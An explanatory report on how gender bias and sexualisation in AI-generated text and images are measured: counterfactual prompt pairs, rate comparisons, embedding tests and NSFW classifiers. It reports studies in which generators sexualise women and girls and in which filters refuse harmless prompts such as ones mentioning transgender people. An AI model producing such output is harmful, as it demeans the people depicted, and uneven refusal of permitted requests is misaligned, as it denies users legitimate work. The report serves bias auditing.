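# Gender bias and sexualisation in AI-generated text and images: how they are measured, and whether models can explain them

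## What gender bias and sexualisation mean, and how the models work

Generative AI models write text and make pictures on request. A model has a gender bias if it systematically portrays or treats people differently by gender when the task gives no reason to. Sexualisation means presenting a person in a sexual way, through dress, pose, framing or wording, when the request did not call for it. Lensa, an AI photo editor, showed both problems. It caused a public outcry because it sexualised pictures of women and girls but not of men, as Wolfe, Yang and colleagues (2022) recount in *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification*.

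Most complaints start with a single output. Someone asks for a portrait of a woman engineer and gets her in a low-cut top, or asks for a short story and finds that the narrator describes the heroine's figure before she has done anything. The user wants to know whether this was chance or a pattern, and why it happened. One output can't answer even the first question, because outputs are partly random and the same request can give a different result each time. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study of OpenAI's ChatGPT, shows how hard it can be to tell. When asked for projects in "ECE", ChatGPT sometimes suggested education projects and sometimes engineering ones, and the mix differed between two user names. When the researchers changed "5" projects to "some" projects, the mix became the same for both names.

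### Forms of gender bias

Gender bias can lie in who appears in the output (representation), how the output shows them (portrayal), or how the model treats the user.

Representation is the easiest to count. For *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) wrote 3,217 prompts about everyday activities, objects and settings that left gender open. They made 200 pictures per prompt with each of five text-to-image models, which produce pictures from written descriptions. Software labelled the perceived gender of the people in the pictures. The researchers discarded pictures with no people or with people of different genders, which left 2,293,295. They then measured the share of pictures showing women and the share showing men for each prompt.

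Counting of that sort stops working once the user names the gender. A model asked for a woman firefighter draws a woman firefighter, and the count comes out perfect whatever she is doing in the picture. Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Strike a POSE*, call what remains depiction bias, and they define it exactly. Take two prompts for the same job that are identical except for gender (a counterfactual pair) and run both from the same starting noise, so that only the gender word can cause a difference. Let φ be a list of numbers recording visual facts that the request left open, such as pose, gaze, framing, clothing and whatever the person is holding. The depiction bias for job p is then the average difference over many pairs:

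β(p) = average of [φ(woman in job p) − φ(man in job p)]

The list excludes hair and facial hair because they show the gender that the user asked for. Running the same pairs with no job in the prompt gives a baseline, β(∅), and β(p) − β(∅) is what the job adds. For example, using invented numbers, if the woman engineer faces the camera in 70 out of 100 pictures and the man in 30 out of 100, the gap is 0.4. If a woman and a man with no stated job differ by 0.1, the job accounts for the other 0.3. The definition doesn't measure harm, so people still have to decide whether a difference such as a smile or an unbuttoned shirt matters.

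Gender bias can also affect the person using the model. Eloundou and colleagues use the term first-person fairness for fairness toward the user, as distinct from fairness toward third parties such as job applicants whose CVs a model ranks. Because ChatGPT can store a user's name, the researchers could replay the first message of a chat as if someone with a different name had sent it. They compared the quality of the replies, looked for pairs that reinforce a harmful stereotype (Mary gets advice to become a nurse, John to become a doctor), and searched for broader differences in style and content. Some of those broader differences are harmless. For example, a user may want a story whose hero shares their gender. With Lensa, the bias affected both how women were portrayed and how users were treated, because the woman in the sexualised portrait was often also the customer.

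Sexualisation concerns how people are portrayed, and it only partly overlaps with gender bias. If a model undressed women and men equally often, it would sexualise people without gender bias. Drawing every nurse as a woman working in uniform would be gender bias, but it wouldn't sexualise anyone.

### Sexualisation and objectification in psychology

The American Psychological Association's *Report of the APA Task Force on the Sexualization of Girls* (2007) gives a widely used definition of sexualisation. A person is sexualised if any one of four conditions holds: their value comes only from their sexual appeal or behaviour; others hold them to a standard that equates being attractive with being sexy; others treat them as a thing for sexual use; or others impose sexuality on them inappropriately. Although the report's title refers to girls, the definition applies to anyone, including men.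 The last condition matters most for AI output, and it suggests a practical test, which is to compare the output with the request and see what the model added.

Researchers who study pictures break sexualisation down into visible traits. PBS, the American public broadcaster, reported on studies whose coders looked at features such as pose, facial expression, camera angle, clothing and which body parts were showing. In a magazine-cover analysis co-written by the sociologist Erin Hatton, the share of sexualised men rose from 11 per cent in the 1960s to 17 per cent in the 2000s, while the share of sexualised women rose from 44 to 83 per cent. Hatton's main point was that women were much more likely to show many of the traits at once. A yes-or-no label therefore loses some information about how sexualised an image is.

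Sexual objectification, a separate idea, means treating a person as a body or set of body parts and disregarding their thoughts and feelings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Objectification* lists other features philosophers have proposed, including reducing people to how they look and treating them as if they could not speak. In prose, objectification can take a grammatical form. In *Reflecting the Male Gaze*, a study of nineteenth- and twentieth-century novels, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2024) start from the idea that an objectifying text makes women passive, so that things happen to them, and presents them for visual pleasure, with the narrator dwelling on their looks.

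The psychology paper *Objectification leads to depersonalization* (Loughnan et al., 2010) found that people saw objectified women as having less mind and lower moral status than other women. It found the same effect when the objectified people included men.

*More Than a Body* (Gray, Knobe and colleagues, 2011) separates two aspects of mind, agency (the capacity to plan and exercise self-control) and experience (the capacity to feel pain, pleasure and emotion). In one experiment, 159 people read a short description of a student next to a photograph of either the face alone or the face and upper body. Showing the body lowered the average agency rating from 3.23 to 2.90 on a five-point scale and raised the average experience rating from 3.38 to 3.65. In another experiment, with 67 people, a sexual picture of a woman drew lower agency ratings and higher experience ratings than a clothed portrait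 of her. A 2021 replication reproduced all the findings, according to FORRT's *More than a body*, an entry in a public atlas of replications.

The evidence that people credit an objectified woman with fewer thoughts is therefore stronger than the evidence that they credit her with fewer feelings. However, Kellie, Blake and Brooks (2019), in *What drives female objectification?*, showed 56 photographs of women to 1,695 people and found that participants attributed less mental capacity and less moral status to women who looked open to casual sex. The effects can also be very small. In *Class and objectification*, sexualised people scored 4.75 for mind and the others 4.84, and the gap was not statistically significant when the researchers adjusted for participants' own sense of their social class instead of an objective measure of it.

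This dispute reaches into AI research. When Wolfe and colleagues carried psychologists' experiments over to CLIP, a family of models that match images with text, they treated a weaker link between a woman's picture and words for emotion as a sign of objectification. That is the contested half of the claim. (Reading an emotion off a face is not quite the same as granting someone the capacity to feel, which eases the conflict somewhat.)

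### Nudity, attractiveness and requests for sexual content

Bare skin is a poor guide to sexualisation. Bernard et al. (2018) recorded the brain's electrical response while people looked at upright and upside-down bodies. Turning a body upside down normally enlarges an early response called the N170, which typically doesn't happen with objects. If a picture of a person produces no such difference, the researchers infer that viewers are processing the person more as they would an object. A suggestive posture affected the result, but the amount of skin on show made no difference in any of the three experiments. The method needs some caution because FORRT's *Integrating Sexual Objectification With Object Versus Person Recognition* lists two attempts to repeat an earlier study that also relied on upside-down bodies, both with mixed results. However, Gray and colleagues found that plain nude portraits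 lowered ratings of agency when posture and expression were held constant.

Beach pictures are a hard case because the setting gives a good reason for swimwear, and a man in trunks shows more skin than a woman in a one-piece. If he is wading out of the water while she poses suggestively for the camera, the picture sexualises her, but a measure of bare skin would give him the higher score.

Attractiveness is harder to separate from sexualisation because the two so often occur together. Across the 56 photographs that Kellie and colleagues used, ratings of attractiveness and of apparent openness to casual sex correlated at 0.70. Yet people tended to credit women with more mind and moral standing when they looked more attractive, and with less when they looked more open to casual sex. Suppose a model, asked for a judge at work, draws the woman as a flawless thirty-year-old in full make-up and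 the man as sixty and tired, both in robes. That is gender bias in portrayal, but it is not yet sexualisation, which needs something sexual in the dress, pose or framing. Still, a model that could only draw successful women as glamorous would come close to meeting the American Psychological Association's condition about equating attractive with sexy, and reasonable raters will disagree about when it does.

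An erotic scene between adults, written for a user who requested one, is not sexualisation, because the request called for sexual content. The American Psychological Association drew a similar line, separating sexualisation from healthy sexuality and considering explicit material only where it met one of the four conditions. Bernard et al. likewise note that people can have sex with a partner without thinking of the partner as a sexual object. But a requested love scene still objectifies the woman and shows gender bias if it gives the man doubts, memories and dialogue but describes only the woman's body, since the user did not ask for that difference in treatment.

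### How a language model produces text

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word (strictly, each token, which may be part of a word), given the text so far. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, adjusting its internal numbers so that the word that actually came next gets a higher probability. To write, the program draws a word at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The draw introduces chance, but a consistent pattern in the output would come from the probabilities. If different words follow "she wore" and "he wore" in the training text, learning the difference improves the model's predictions, so training pushes the model to learn it. Eloundou and colleagues cite an early language model that completed the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker".

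Chatbots then get further training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of instructions followed well. In reinforcement learning, it produces replies, receives scores often based on human preferences, and shifts toward replies that score higher. Eloundou and colleagues show how one model, GPT-4o-mini, answered the prompt "What is 44:4" before and after reinforcement learning. Before, its reply to a user named Melissa was about a ratio of adults to infants, while its reply to a user named Anthony mentioned chromosomes and genetic algorithms. The finished model answered 11 to both. The researchers warn against concluding anything from one or two responses, and the example shows only that a model's behaviour depends on its later training as well as on the text it first learned from.

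### How a text-to-image model produces a picture

An image generator has to connect words with pixels, and many systems from 2021 to 2023 used CLIP to do this. As Wolfe and colleagues describe it, one part of CLIP turns a text into a list of numbers, and another turns an image into a list of the same length. Each list is a direction in a space with many dimensions. The similarity of a text and an image is the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Training on a batch of captioned images raises the cosine between each image and its own caption and lowers the cosine between that image and every other caption in the batch. After enough batches, images end up close to the words that tend to accompany them.

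Those words came from the web. CLIP's training set held 400 million images with captions, collected using search terms that included every word occurring at least 100 times in English Wikipedia. LAION-400M is an open collection of similar size, and its successor, LAION-5B, has 5.85 billion image-text pairs. The captions are whatever text appeared beside a picture, so if web pages pair the word "woman" with a particular kind of picture, distances in CLIP's space will reflect that.

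Stable Diffusion, a widely used open generator from 2022, relied on CLIP's text encoder to turn the user's prompt into numbers. It was also trained on LAION pairs that had been filtered with CLIP. Some later generators use other text encoders, so this description best fits systems from around 2022.

The picture itself begins as random noise. A diffusion model, the type to which Stable Diffusion belongs, removes the noise over a fixed number of steps. At each step, as Chakraborty and colleagues set out, it typically makes one prediction with the prompt and one without, and combines them:

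guided prediction = prediction without prompt + λ × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

Setting λ above 1 exaggerates whatever the prompt changes. If the word "woman" shifts the prediction toward a certain pose, λ multiplies that shift too. The early, noisy steps determine the layout, and later steps fill in detail. The randomness comes from the seed, a number that determines the starting noise.

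A short prompt leaves nearly all of an image's details unspecified. "A photograph of a woman working as an engineer" does not specify her age, her clothes or where she is looking, but the model must still produce a complete image. The details it adds depend on the random noise it starts from and on patterns it learned in training.

### Where an answer could come from

The user with the engineer's portrait can look for evidence in the model's outputs, its training data, or its statements about itself. A large number of outputs from matched requests can separate a consistent pattern from chance. The training data, if the developer gives access to them, can show whether the pattern was already there and how strong it was. Asking the model is easy, and many people try it first. Some press a chatbot until it generates an admission of sexism. The result is a self-explanation, the model's own statement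 in words of why it produced an output. The model generates that statement one word at a time, just as it generates a story, and researchers have to test separately whether the statement matches what actually produced the output.

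## Designing a fair comparison: prompts, samples and rates

Learning whether the woman engineer's portrait was chance or part of a pattern requires an audit. The auditor writes prompts, generates many outputs from each, labels every output (as sexualised or not, for example) and compares the rates for women and men. A mistake at any step can create a false gap between the rates or hide a real one.

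### Neutral prompts and counterfactual pairs

A neutral prompt, such as "a person working as an engineer", leaves gender open and so shows which gender the model draws by default. It is much less useful for comparing how women and men look, because they tend to appear in different scenes. The models that Girrbach and colleagues tested drew women in about 83 per cent of pictures for a group of yoga-related prompts and about 3 per cent for prompts about mowing. An auditor who pooled those pictures would probably find the women in tighter clothes, but couldn't tell whether gender or the activity was the reason.

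Neutral wording is also hard to achieve. Girrbach and colleagues wrote each prompt in five ways, beginning with "a person", "an individual", "someone", "a friend" or "a colleague", and found that the choice caused no significant skew. But about 98 per cent of the pictures from one group of prompts, which mentioned a son, showed men. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) gives examples in which extra words such as "pink" or "child" made the pictures more likely to show women, although the place in the prompt did not.

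A counterfactual pair avoids the yoga problem because both prompts request the same scene. The method also works for text, using two requests for the same story that differ only in the hero's gender. Researchers also use such swaps to test a model's explanations of its answers. However, a pair can't show which gender the model draws when the user doesn't specify one.

In *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2023) combined the two approaches. They took captions that mentioned a "person" or "people" and made a feminine and a masculine version of each by changing that one word. With some sentences about professions, this gave about 73,000 triplets, each using one seed for all three prompts. The neutral picture consistently resembled the masculine one more than the feminine one. On one similarity measure, where 1 is a perfect match, Stable Diffusion 2.0 scored 0.817 for neutral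 against masculine and 0.797 for neutral against feminine. The gap was small but ran in the same direction in every set of captions and all three versions of the model. It also held when the researchers ran a single triplet with 1,000 different seeds.

Changing the gender word in the prompt changed other parts of the image as well as the person. In most caption sets, objects the prompt named appeared about equally often for women and men, but objects the model added on its own did not. Images of men had more sports-related items, and images of women had more children and food. An auditor therefore has to decide in advance which differences count, or risk picking out whichever gaps happen to be large. Chakraborty and colleagues guarded against this by fixing their list of visual features before they compared the genders. They also instructed the software that described the pictures to call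 everyone "the person".

### Prompts in languages with grammatical gender

In many languages a neutral prompt is barely possible, because nearly every noun is masculine or feminine. *Beyond Content* (Saeed, Raza and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this matters. The researchers chose 200 nouns, 40 each from French, Spanish, German, Italian and Russian, whose grammatical gender conflicts with the stereotype, such as the feminine French *une sentinelle* (a guard) and the masculine German *der Wildfang* (a tomboy). They wrote four prompts for each noun, each in the noun's own language and in English and Chinese translation. They made four pictures from each version of each prompt with each of three generators (DALL-E 3, Ideogram 3 and Flux 1.1 Pro), or 28,800 in all. Three image-reading models then labelled the gender in each picture, and a label counted only if at least two agreed.

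Masculine nouns raised men's share of the pictures to about 74 per cent, 51 points more than with the English translations, and the difference was statistically significant in all 15 combinations of language and generator. Feminine nouns raised women's share by only 3 points over English, to 38 per cent, and the difference was significant in just 7 of the 15 combinations. (The abstract puts women's share in English at 28 per cent, but the detailed results average about 35, which fits the 3-point rise.) Compared with Chinese, the increases were 42 points for masculine nouns and 18 for feminine ones. The researchers suspect that developers have done more to correct gender bias in English, though they can't confirm this with their data.

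The results differed widely between generators, which the averages don't show. French feminine nouns raised women's share by 38 points with Flux, while German ones lowered it by 28 points with DALL-E 3. The software labelled 5.1 per cent of pictures from prompts in the gendered languages "neither", against 0.4 per cent from English prompts. The main results exclude these pictures, but including them didn't change the overall pattern.

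The masculine result probably overstates the effect of grammar. The English meanings listed for some masculine nouns explicitly refer to women, such as "intellectual women" for the French *un bas-bleu*. If the English prompts used those words, they would produce few men. The word list also labels *sage-femme* (midwife) and *starlette* as masculine, though both are feminine in French. Adjectives and possessives in the prompts also matched the noun's gender, so the generators received several gender cues at once. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that findings from an audit in English hold for other languages.

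### Comparing two rates

Suppose a reviewer flags x_w of n_w pictures of women and x_m of n_m pictures of men as sexualised. The two rates are p_w = x_w / n_w and p_m = x_m / n_m, and there are two common ways to compare them:

difference: D = p_w − p_m

ratio: R = p_w / p_m

It helps to report both the ratio of two rates and the difference between them. Rates of 30 and 10 per cent have a ratio of 3, as do rates of 0.3 and 0.1 per cent, but the difference is 20 percentage points in the first case and 0.2 in the second.

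Another batch of pictures would give slightly different rates, so the difference needs a margin of error. The usual 95 per cent interval is:

D ± 1.96 × √[ p_w(1 − p_w)/n_w + p_m(1 − p_m)/n_m ]

If an auditor repeated the whole exercise many times with large samples, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true difference. Suppose an auditor flags 30 of 100 pictures of women and 10 of 100 pictures of men, a gap of 20 points. The square root is 0.055, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.107, so the interval runs from about 9 to 31 points. If the auditor had made only 20 pictures of each and flagged 6 and 2, the gap would still be 20 points, but the interval would run from about −4 to 44. That interval includes zero, so the auditor couldn't rule out that the model treats women and men alike.

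The ratio R is 3 in both audits, and a ratio of 1 would mean no gap. The limits of its usual 95% confidence interval are R divided and multiplied by e^(1.96 × √(1/x_w − 1/n_w + 1/x_m − 1/n_m)). The interval is about 1.6 to 5.8 for the larger audit and 0.7 to 13 for the smaller one.

These formulas are approximations, justified by the central limit theorem (CLT), that work best with large samples. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested the simple interval for a single rate on simulated data. With 100 test items, intervals meant to contain the true rate 95 per cent of the time did so only 92.5 per cent of the time. The formula fails when the observed rate is 0 or 100 per cent. If a reviewer flags none of 20 pictures of men, it gives an interval of zero width, as though the true rate were certainly zero. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues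 recommend instead, runs from 0 to about 16 per cent in that case. They also recommend a Bayesian method, which starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely and updates on the counts.

The simple formula also treats every picture as a separate piece of evidence, but a hundred pictures from five prompts provide less evidence than a hundred independent ones. If one of the prompts is set on a beach, it may supply most of the flags, and five other prompts could give a very different rate. Bowyer and colleagues found that with small samples, only a Bayesian method that modelled this kind of grouping directly gave reliable intervals. An auditor with a fixed budget often does better to write more prompts than to generate more pictures from each.

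Using the same seeds for women and men can make the comparison more precise, because variation shared by the two pictures in a pair cancels out. Suppose a reviewer looks at 100 pairs and flags both pictures in 8, only the woman in 22 and only the man in 2. The rates are still 30 and 10 per cent, but an interval calculated from the differences within pairs runs from about 11 to 29 points, instead of 9 to 31. The auditor still needs many seeds, since the starting noise from any one seed may favour a particular pose. Some products don't let the auditor choose seeds. *CuRe* (2025), a study of cultural gaps in image generators, points out that DALL-E 3 has no seed setting.

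### Refusals and blacked-out images

Image generators don't always return an image. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark, distinguishes system blocks, which return an error or nothing, from written refusals by the model. Some filters replace the picture with a black square. Ungless, Ross and Lauscher (2023), in *Stereotypes and Smut*, got black squares from Stable Diffusion even for the prompt "A woman", and the same prompt could produce three pictures and one square.

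The losses can be large and uneven. In *CuRe*, DALL-E 3 returned pictures for only 33.5 per cent of requests in the "People" category, compared with 78 to 98 per cent in categories such as art and food. When Ungless and colleagues asked DALL-E 2 for a smiling person stroking a dog, it refused some versions containing "transgender" or "cisgender" but accepted "man", "woman" and "person".

Leaving blocked images out of an audit may remove the sexualised pictures it was meant to count. Suppose an auditor requests 100 images of women and 100 of men, and the filter blocks 20 of the women and 2 of the men. A reviewer then flags 12 of the 80 remaining images of women and 10 of the 98 remaining images of men, or about 15 and 10 per cent. If every blocked picture was sexualised, the true rates were 32 and 12 per cent, a gap of 20 percentage points instead of about 5. If none was, the gap was only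 2 points. An auditor who cannot see the blocked pictures can still report the result under both assumptions. The report should also include the block rates, since blocking 20 images of women and 2 of men is itself a difference in treatment. *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models* (2023) recommends that filters limit explicit images while keeping differences between groups as small as possible.

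Filters also make models harder to compare. *OVERT* (2025), a test of refusals of harmless prompts, found that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large refused almost nothing, while Flux 1.1 Pro, which checks the finished picture, tended to reject harmless prompts on topics close to sexual or otherwise unsafe content. One remedy is to compare models only on items they all handled. *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026), a study of how well models predict viewers' emotions, did this after GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blocked some of its pictures. This was sensible for that study but would be a poor choice for an audit of sexualisation, because the pictures GPT-4.1 blocked were exactly the ones with nudity or explicit sexual content.

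### Hidden changes to the prompt

Consumer products may change a user's prompt before it reaches the image generator. Hammad and Sowah (2025), in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, found that DALL-E 3 favoured women, while two versions of Stable Diffusion favoured men. They noticed that OpenAI was changing their prompts, which may explain the result. They also found that Meta's Emu, which they used through WhatsApp, drew on information about the user. Two auditors could therefore type the same prompt and get different results because of their accounts.

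Many newer generators pass the prompt through a language model that follows standing instructions, known as the system prompt. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) compared four such generators with four that lack this step, using 1,024 prompts and ten pictures per prompt. The generators with a language model showed more demographic skew. To see why, the researchers turned the processed prompts back into readable text and found gendered words that the original prompts didn't contain. The demographic traits in this text matched those in the pictures 64 per cent of the time. When the researchers removed the system prompt, the gendered words became much rarer.

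Prompt rewriting weakens a counterfactual pair, because two prompts that differ by one word when typed may differ by many after rewriting. The comparison is still a fair test of the product, since users get the rewriting too, but it can't show whether the gap comes from the image generator or the rewriting. To find that out, an auditor needs access to the rewritten prompts or to a generator that runs without rewriting.

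### Deciding who is a woman or a man

The prompts in a counterfactual pair specify the gender, and modern generators nearly always follow them. Chakraborty and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 2.0 drew the requested gender in 97.4 per cent of pictures and that three newer models did so every time. When the prompt is neutral, a person or a program has to judge gender from appearance. Girrbach and colleagues used software to isolate each figure from its background before labelling it, so that a kitchen or a garage couldn't influence the label.

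They also discarded pictures in which no one's gender was clear, and dropped a prompt if fewer than 100 of its 200 pictures were usable. Together with their other exclusions, this removed about 29 per cent of the original 3.2 million pictures. For the generator Flux, about 97 per cent of the pictures from prompts about occupations remained, but only 58 per cent of those from prompts about objects.

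A generated figure has no gender identity, so its gender label records only how it looks. Girrbach and colleagues used just two categories because current generators don't draw features that clearly signal a non-binary gender, and labelling software rarely includes a non-binary option. These reasons are practical, but the resulting statistics leave out non-binary people.

Naming the identity in the prompt avoids this problem. Ungless and colleagues did this with three image generators and had six people label 984 images. The labellers saw nudity or implied nudity in 14 per cent of images for "two-spirit" (a term used by some Indigenous North Americans) and 12 per cent for trans identities. Both rates were significantly higher than those for plain words such as "man" and "woman". An audit limited to women and men would have missed the groups with the highest rates. Prompts with the word "cisgender",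 meaning not transgender, produced nudity in 8 per cent of images. The researchers suggest that the letters "gender" may be partly responsible. If so, comparing "transgender woman" with "woman" mixes the effect of the identity with the effect of adding any word that contains "gender".

### When the background changes the score

Even with correct gender labels, a bias score can depend on what surrounds the person in the photograph. Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues showed this in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) for models that read images rather than generate them. Standard benchmarks use photographs of real women and men. Some models answer questions such as whether the person could become a teacher, and the score is the share of "yes" answers for men minus the share for women. For CLIP models, the score measures how uneven the gender split is among the 1,000 photographs that best match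 a prompt such as "a photo of a doctor".

The women and men in these photographs appear in different surroundings. To measure this, the researchers trained classifiers to guess gender from one feature at a time, where random guessing would be right half the time. They then altered each feature at three strengths and recalculated the bias scores. The alterations shifted the hue, changed the brightness, blacked out 10, 20 or 30 per cent of the objects, or blurred the background. People could still recognise gender in at least 99.5 per cent of the altered pictures they checked. The researchers measured the shift as:

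shift = 100 × |original score − new score| / |original score|

The table gives the range of results across four benchmarks, with shifts at the weakest setting.

| Feature | Accuracy of guessing gender from it alone | Shift in question-answering models | Shift in CLIP models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 71–81% | 1–49% | 3–22% |
| Background | 58–66% | 6–175% | 4–43% |
| Colour | 56–68% | 0.2–23% | 0.5–1.2% |
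| Lighting | 50–60% | 0.2–6% | 0.4–3% |

The largest percentages come partly from small starting scores. The 175 per cent shift came from blurring the background, which raised one model's gap from 0.9 to 2.5 percentage points and made it look more biased. On one benchmark, Qwen2-VL went from least biased to second most biased when the researchers blacked out objects, but its original lead was tiny, as the three lowest scores were 0.65, 0.68 and 0.72 points. The study also covered only fairly small question-answering models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, so larger models may give steadier scores.

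Hirota and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a benchmark free of such features, because no one can label and balance everything in a photograph. They recommend choosing pictures more carefully and publishing every bias score with its average shift. In their example, a model with a gap of 0.05 and a shift of 10 per cent is more reliably unbiased than one with a gap of 0.03 and a shift of 50 per cent. They also suggest a combined score, bias × (1 + α × shift), where α sets how much stability matters. With the shift written as a fraction, this formula gives the steadier model in their example the lower score only if α is above 2, so reporting the two numbers separately is more informative.

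The same problem can affect audits of image generators whenever software scores the whole picture. Wu and colleagues found that changing "man" to "woman" in the prompt also changes the objects and layout, so using counterfactual pairs doesn't remove the problem. A simple check is to blur or crop out the backgrounds and see whether the gap between women and men remains.

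## Scoring images automatically: embedding tests and nudity classifiers

An audit can produce thousands of pictures, so researchers often score them with software instead of by hand. They have mainly used two tools to measure sexualisation. An embedding association test measures whether CLIP places one group's pictures closer to a concept than another group's. An NSFW classifier scores how likely a single picture is to be sexual or otherwise "not safe for work". With either tool, part of the measured gap between women and men can come from the tool's own errors.

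### How an embedding association test works

The test needs two groups of pictures, X and Y, and two sets of phrases, A and B. For each picture w, the researcher uses CLIP's cosine similarity to calculate how much closer w lies to the A phrases than to the B phrases:

s(w) = average of cos(w, a) over the phrases in A − average of cos(w, b) over the phrases in B

The effect size d then compares the two groups of pictures:

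d = [average of s over X − average of s over Y] / standard deviation of s over all the pictures

A positive d means the X pictures lean toward A more than the Y pictures do, and a negative d means the opposite. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

Because of the division, d measures the gap between the two groups relative to the standard deviation, not the absolute size of the gap. In an invented example, if s averages 0.010 for X and −0.002 for Y, and the standard deviation is 0.010, then d is 1.2. If the gap and the standard deviation were both ten times smaller, d would still be 1.2, though a gap that small might never change which caption CLIP picks. With groups of equal size, d can't go above 2, because a wider gap also raises the standard deviation.

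### Clothing, emotion words and professions in CLIP

Wolfe and colleagues ran the test on eight CLIP models from OpenAI and a ninth, OpenCLIP, which was trained on LAION-400M. Their photographs came from a psychology database of ten white women, who posed from the waist up with angry, sad and happy expressions. Each woman wore a black shirt in half of her pictures and a black bra in the rest. For anger, set A held phrases such as "angry person" and "angry woman", and set B held the same phrases without "angry". Each set had six phrases, each written in five ways. A positive d means the emotion word fitted the fully clothed pictures better.

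Another experiment used 20 pictures of women and 20 of men from Google Images for each of three professions, excluding any that were sexually suggestive. Set A held phrases such as "person to kiss", and set B held job titles. Here a positive d means that women's pictures were more strongly associated with the sexual phrases, relative to the job titles, than men's pictures were.

The table gives d for each model, using the pictures with clearly visible emotions. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

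| CLIP model | Anger | Sadness | Happiness | Scientists | Doctors | Executives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 1.09* | 0.95* | 0.22 | 0.60* | 0.37 | 1.03* |
| ViT-B/16 | 1.26* | 0.51* | 0.68* | 0.11 | 0.79* | 0.76* |
| ViT-L/14 | 0.26 | 0.33 | −1.08* | −0.07 | 1.11* | 0.68* |
| RN50 | 0.70* | 0.44 | −0.24 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 1.20* |
| RN101 | 1.11* | 0.96* | −0.29 | 0.65* | 0.99* | 1.20* |
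| RN50x4 | 0.29 | −0.06 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.88* | 1.13* |
| RN50x16 | 1.26* | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 1.02* | 0.80* |
| RN50x64 | 1.06* | 0.63* | −0.13 | −0.06 | 0.66* | 0.32 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 1.37* | 1.61* | 1.26* | 0.62* | 0.86* | 0.89* |

The effect of clothing was strongest for anger, where it was significant in seven of the nine models and d reached 1.37. It was significant in five models for sadness and in only two for happiness. In ViT-L/14, clothing had no significant effect for anger or sadness, and for happiness it had a strong effect in the opposite direction. That exception matters because ViT-L/14 supplied the text encoder for the version of Stable Diffusion that Wolfe and colleagues later tested. The researchers suggest that "happy" may be the default in online photographs, or that the word may reflect the viewer's pleasure rather than the woman's mood. They thought of these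 explanations after seeing the results and didn't test them.

Heat maps showed which parts of a picture affected the match. They highlighted only the face for fully clothed women, but both the face and the chest for partly clothed women. This fits the idea that the body draws weight away from the facial expression, but the experiment can't show that this happens only to women, because no matching set of photographs of men exists.

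Wolfe and colleagues then checked whether the pattern carried over to a captioning program built on CLIP. They had it write 1,000 captions for each photograph and counted the emotion words. These words appeared less than half as often in captions for the partly clothed women, and words for anger appeared less than once per 1,000 captions. The program used ViT-B/32, one of the models that had shown a large effect, so the captions show that the bias carries over into text but aren't independent evidence of it.

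The profession results were significant in eight models for executives, seven for doctors and three for scientists. ViT-L/14, which showed little effect of clothing, had the highest score for doctors. d can't show which set of phrases accounts for the difference. If CLIP matched men's pictures more closely to "chief executive officer", d would be positive even if women's and men's pictures were equally close to the sexual phrases. Separate averages for each set of phrases would show where the difference lies.

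Eight of the models were trained on the same data, yet their results for anger ranged from 0.26 to 1.26. Either the models' design matters a good deal, or 20 pictures per group, from only ten women, are too few for a steady estimate. A much larger study suggests that design matters less. In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) ran 26 association tests on 131 CLIP models and found that the training dataset predicted the size of the bias, while architecture, number of parameters and amount of data did not. The results for OpenCLIP and OpenAI's ViT-B/32 are consistent with this, since the two models share a design but differ in training data, and OpenCLIP scored higher on every emotion.

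Ghate and colleagues tested links with pleasantness, not sexualisation, but their results show how much association tests depend on their materials. The models linked older people more closely to pleasant things when tested with pictures, but younger people when tested with text. Replacing the usual stimuli with ones that people had rated for pleasantness cut the variance of d by a third in the text-only tests. A single d from one set of pictures and phrases is therefore weak evidence about a model. The evidence is much stronger when d has the same sign across many models and several sets of stimuli.

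### Counting sexualised pictures with a classifier

An association test measures CLIP, not the pictures a generator makes. To score generated pictures, Wolfe and colleagues used a free NSFW classifier by the programmer Gant Laborde. They counted a picture as sexualised if the classifier labelled it "porn", "sexy" or "hentai" (pornographic drawings), rather than "drawing" or "neutral".

They tested Stable Diffusion and VQGAN-CLIP, an older generator that uses CLIP to steer its pictures toward the prompt. The prompts gave only a gender and an age from 12 to 18, and the researchers made 100 pictures for each combination. The rate for girls peaked at 73 per cent with VQGAN-CLIP, at age 17, and at 42 per cent with Stable Diffusion, at ages 14 and 18. The rate for boys never rose above 9 per cent with either generator. For ethical reasons the researchers didn't look at the pictures for ages under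 18, so those rates come only from the classifier.

In *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, Ghosh and Caliskan (2023) used the same classifier to compare nationalities. They wrote 136 prompts for a front-facing photo of a person, man, woman or person of non-binary gender, most of which named one of 27 countries or six continents. Stable Diffusion 2.1 made 50 pictures for each prompt. The average "sexy" score was 0.77 for Venezuelan women, 0.39 for Indian women and 0.16 for British women. Prompts for men averaged 0.04.

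These numbers are average scores, so 0.77 doesn't mean that 77 per cent of the pictures were sexualised, although the paper's introduction treats the scores as probabilities of an NSFW result. The classifier's five scores for a picture should add up to 1, but the averages for Colombian women were 0.73 for "sexy" and 0.51 for "neutral", which already add up to 1.24. The exact values are therefore less trustworthy than the ranking.

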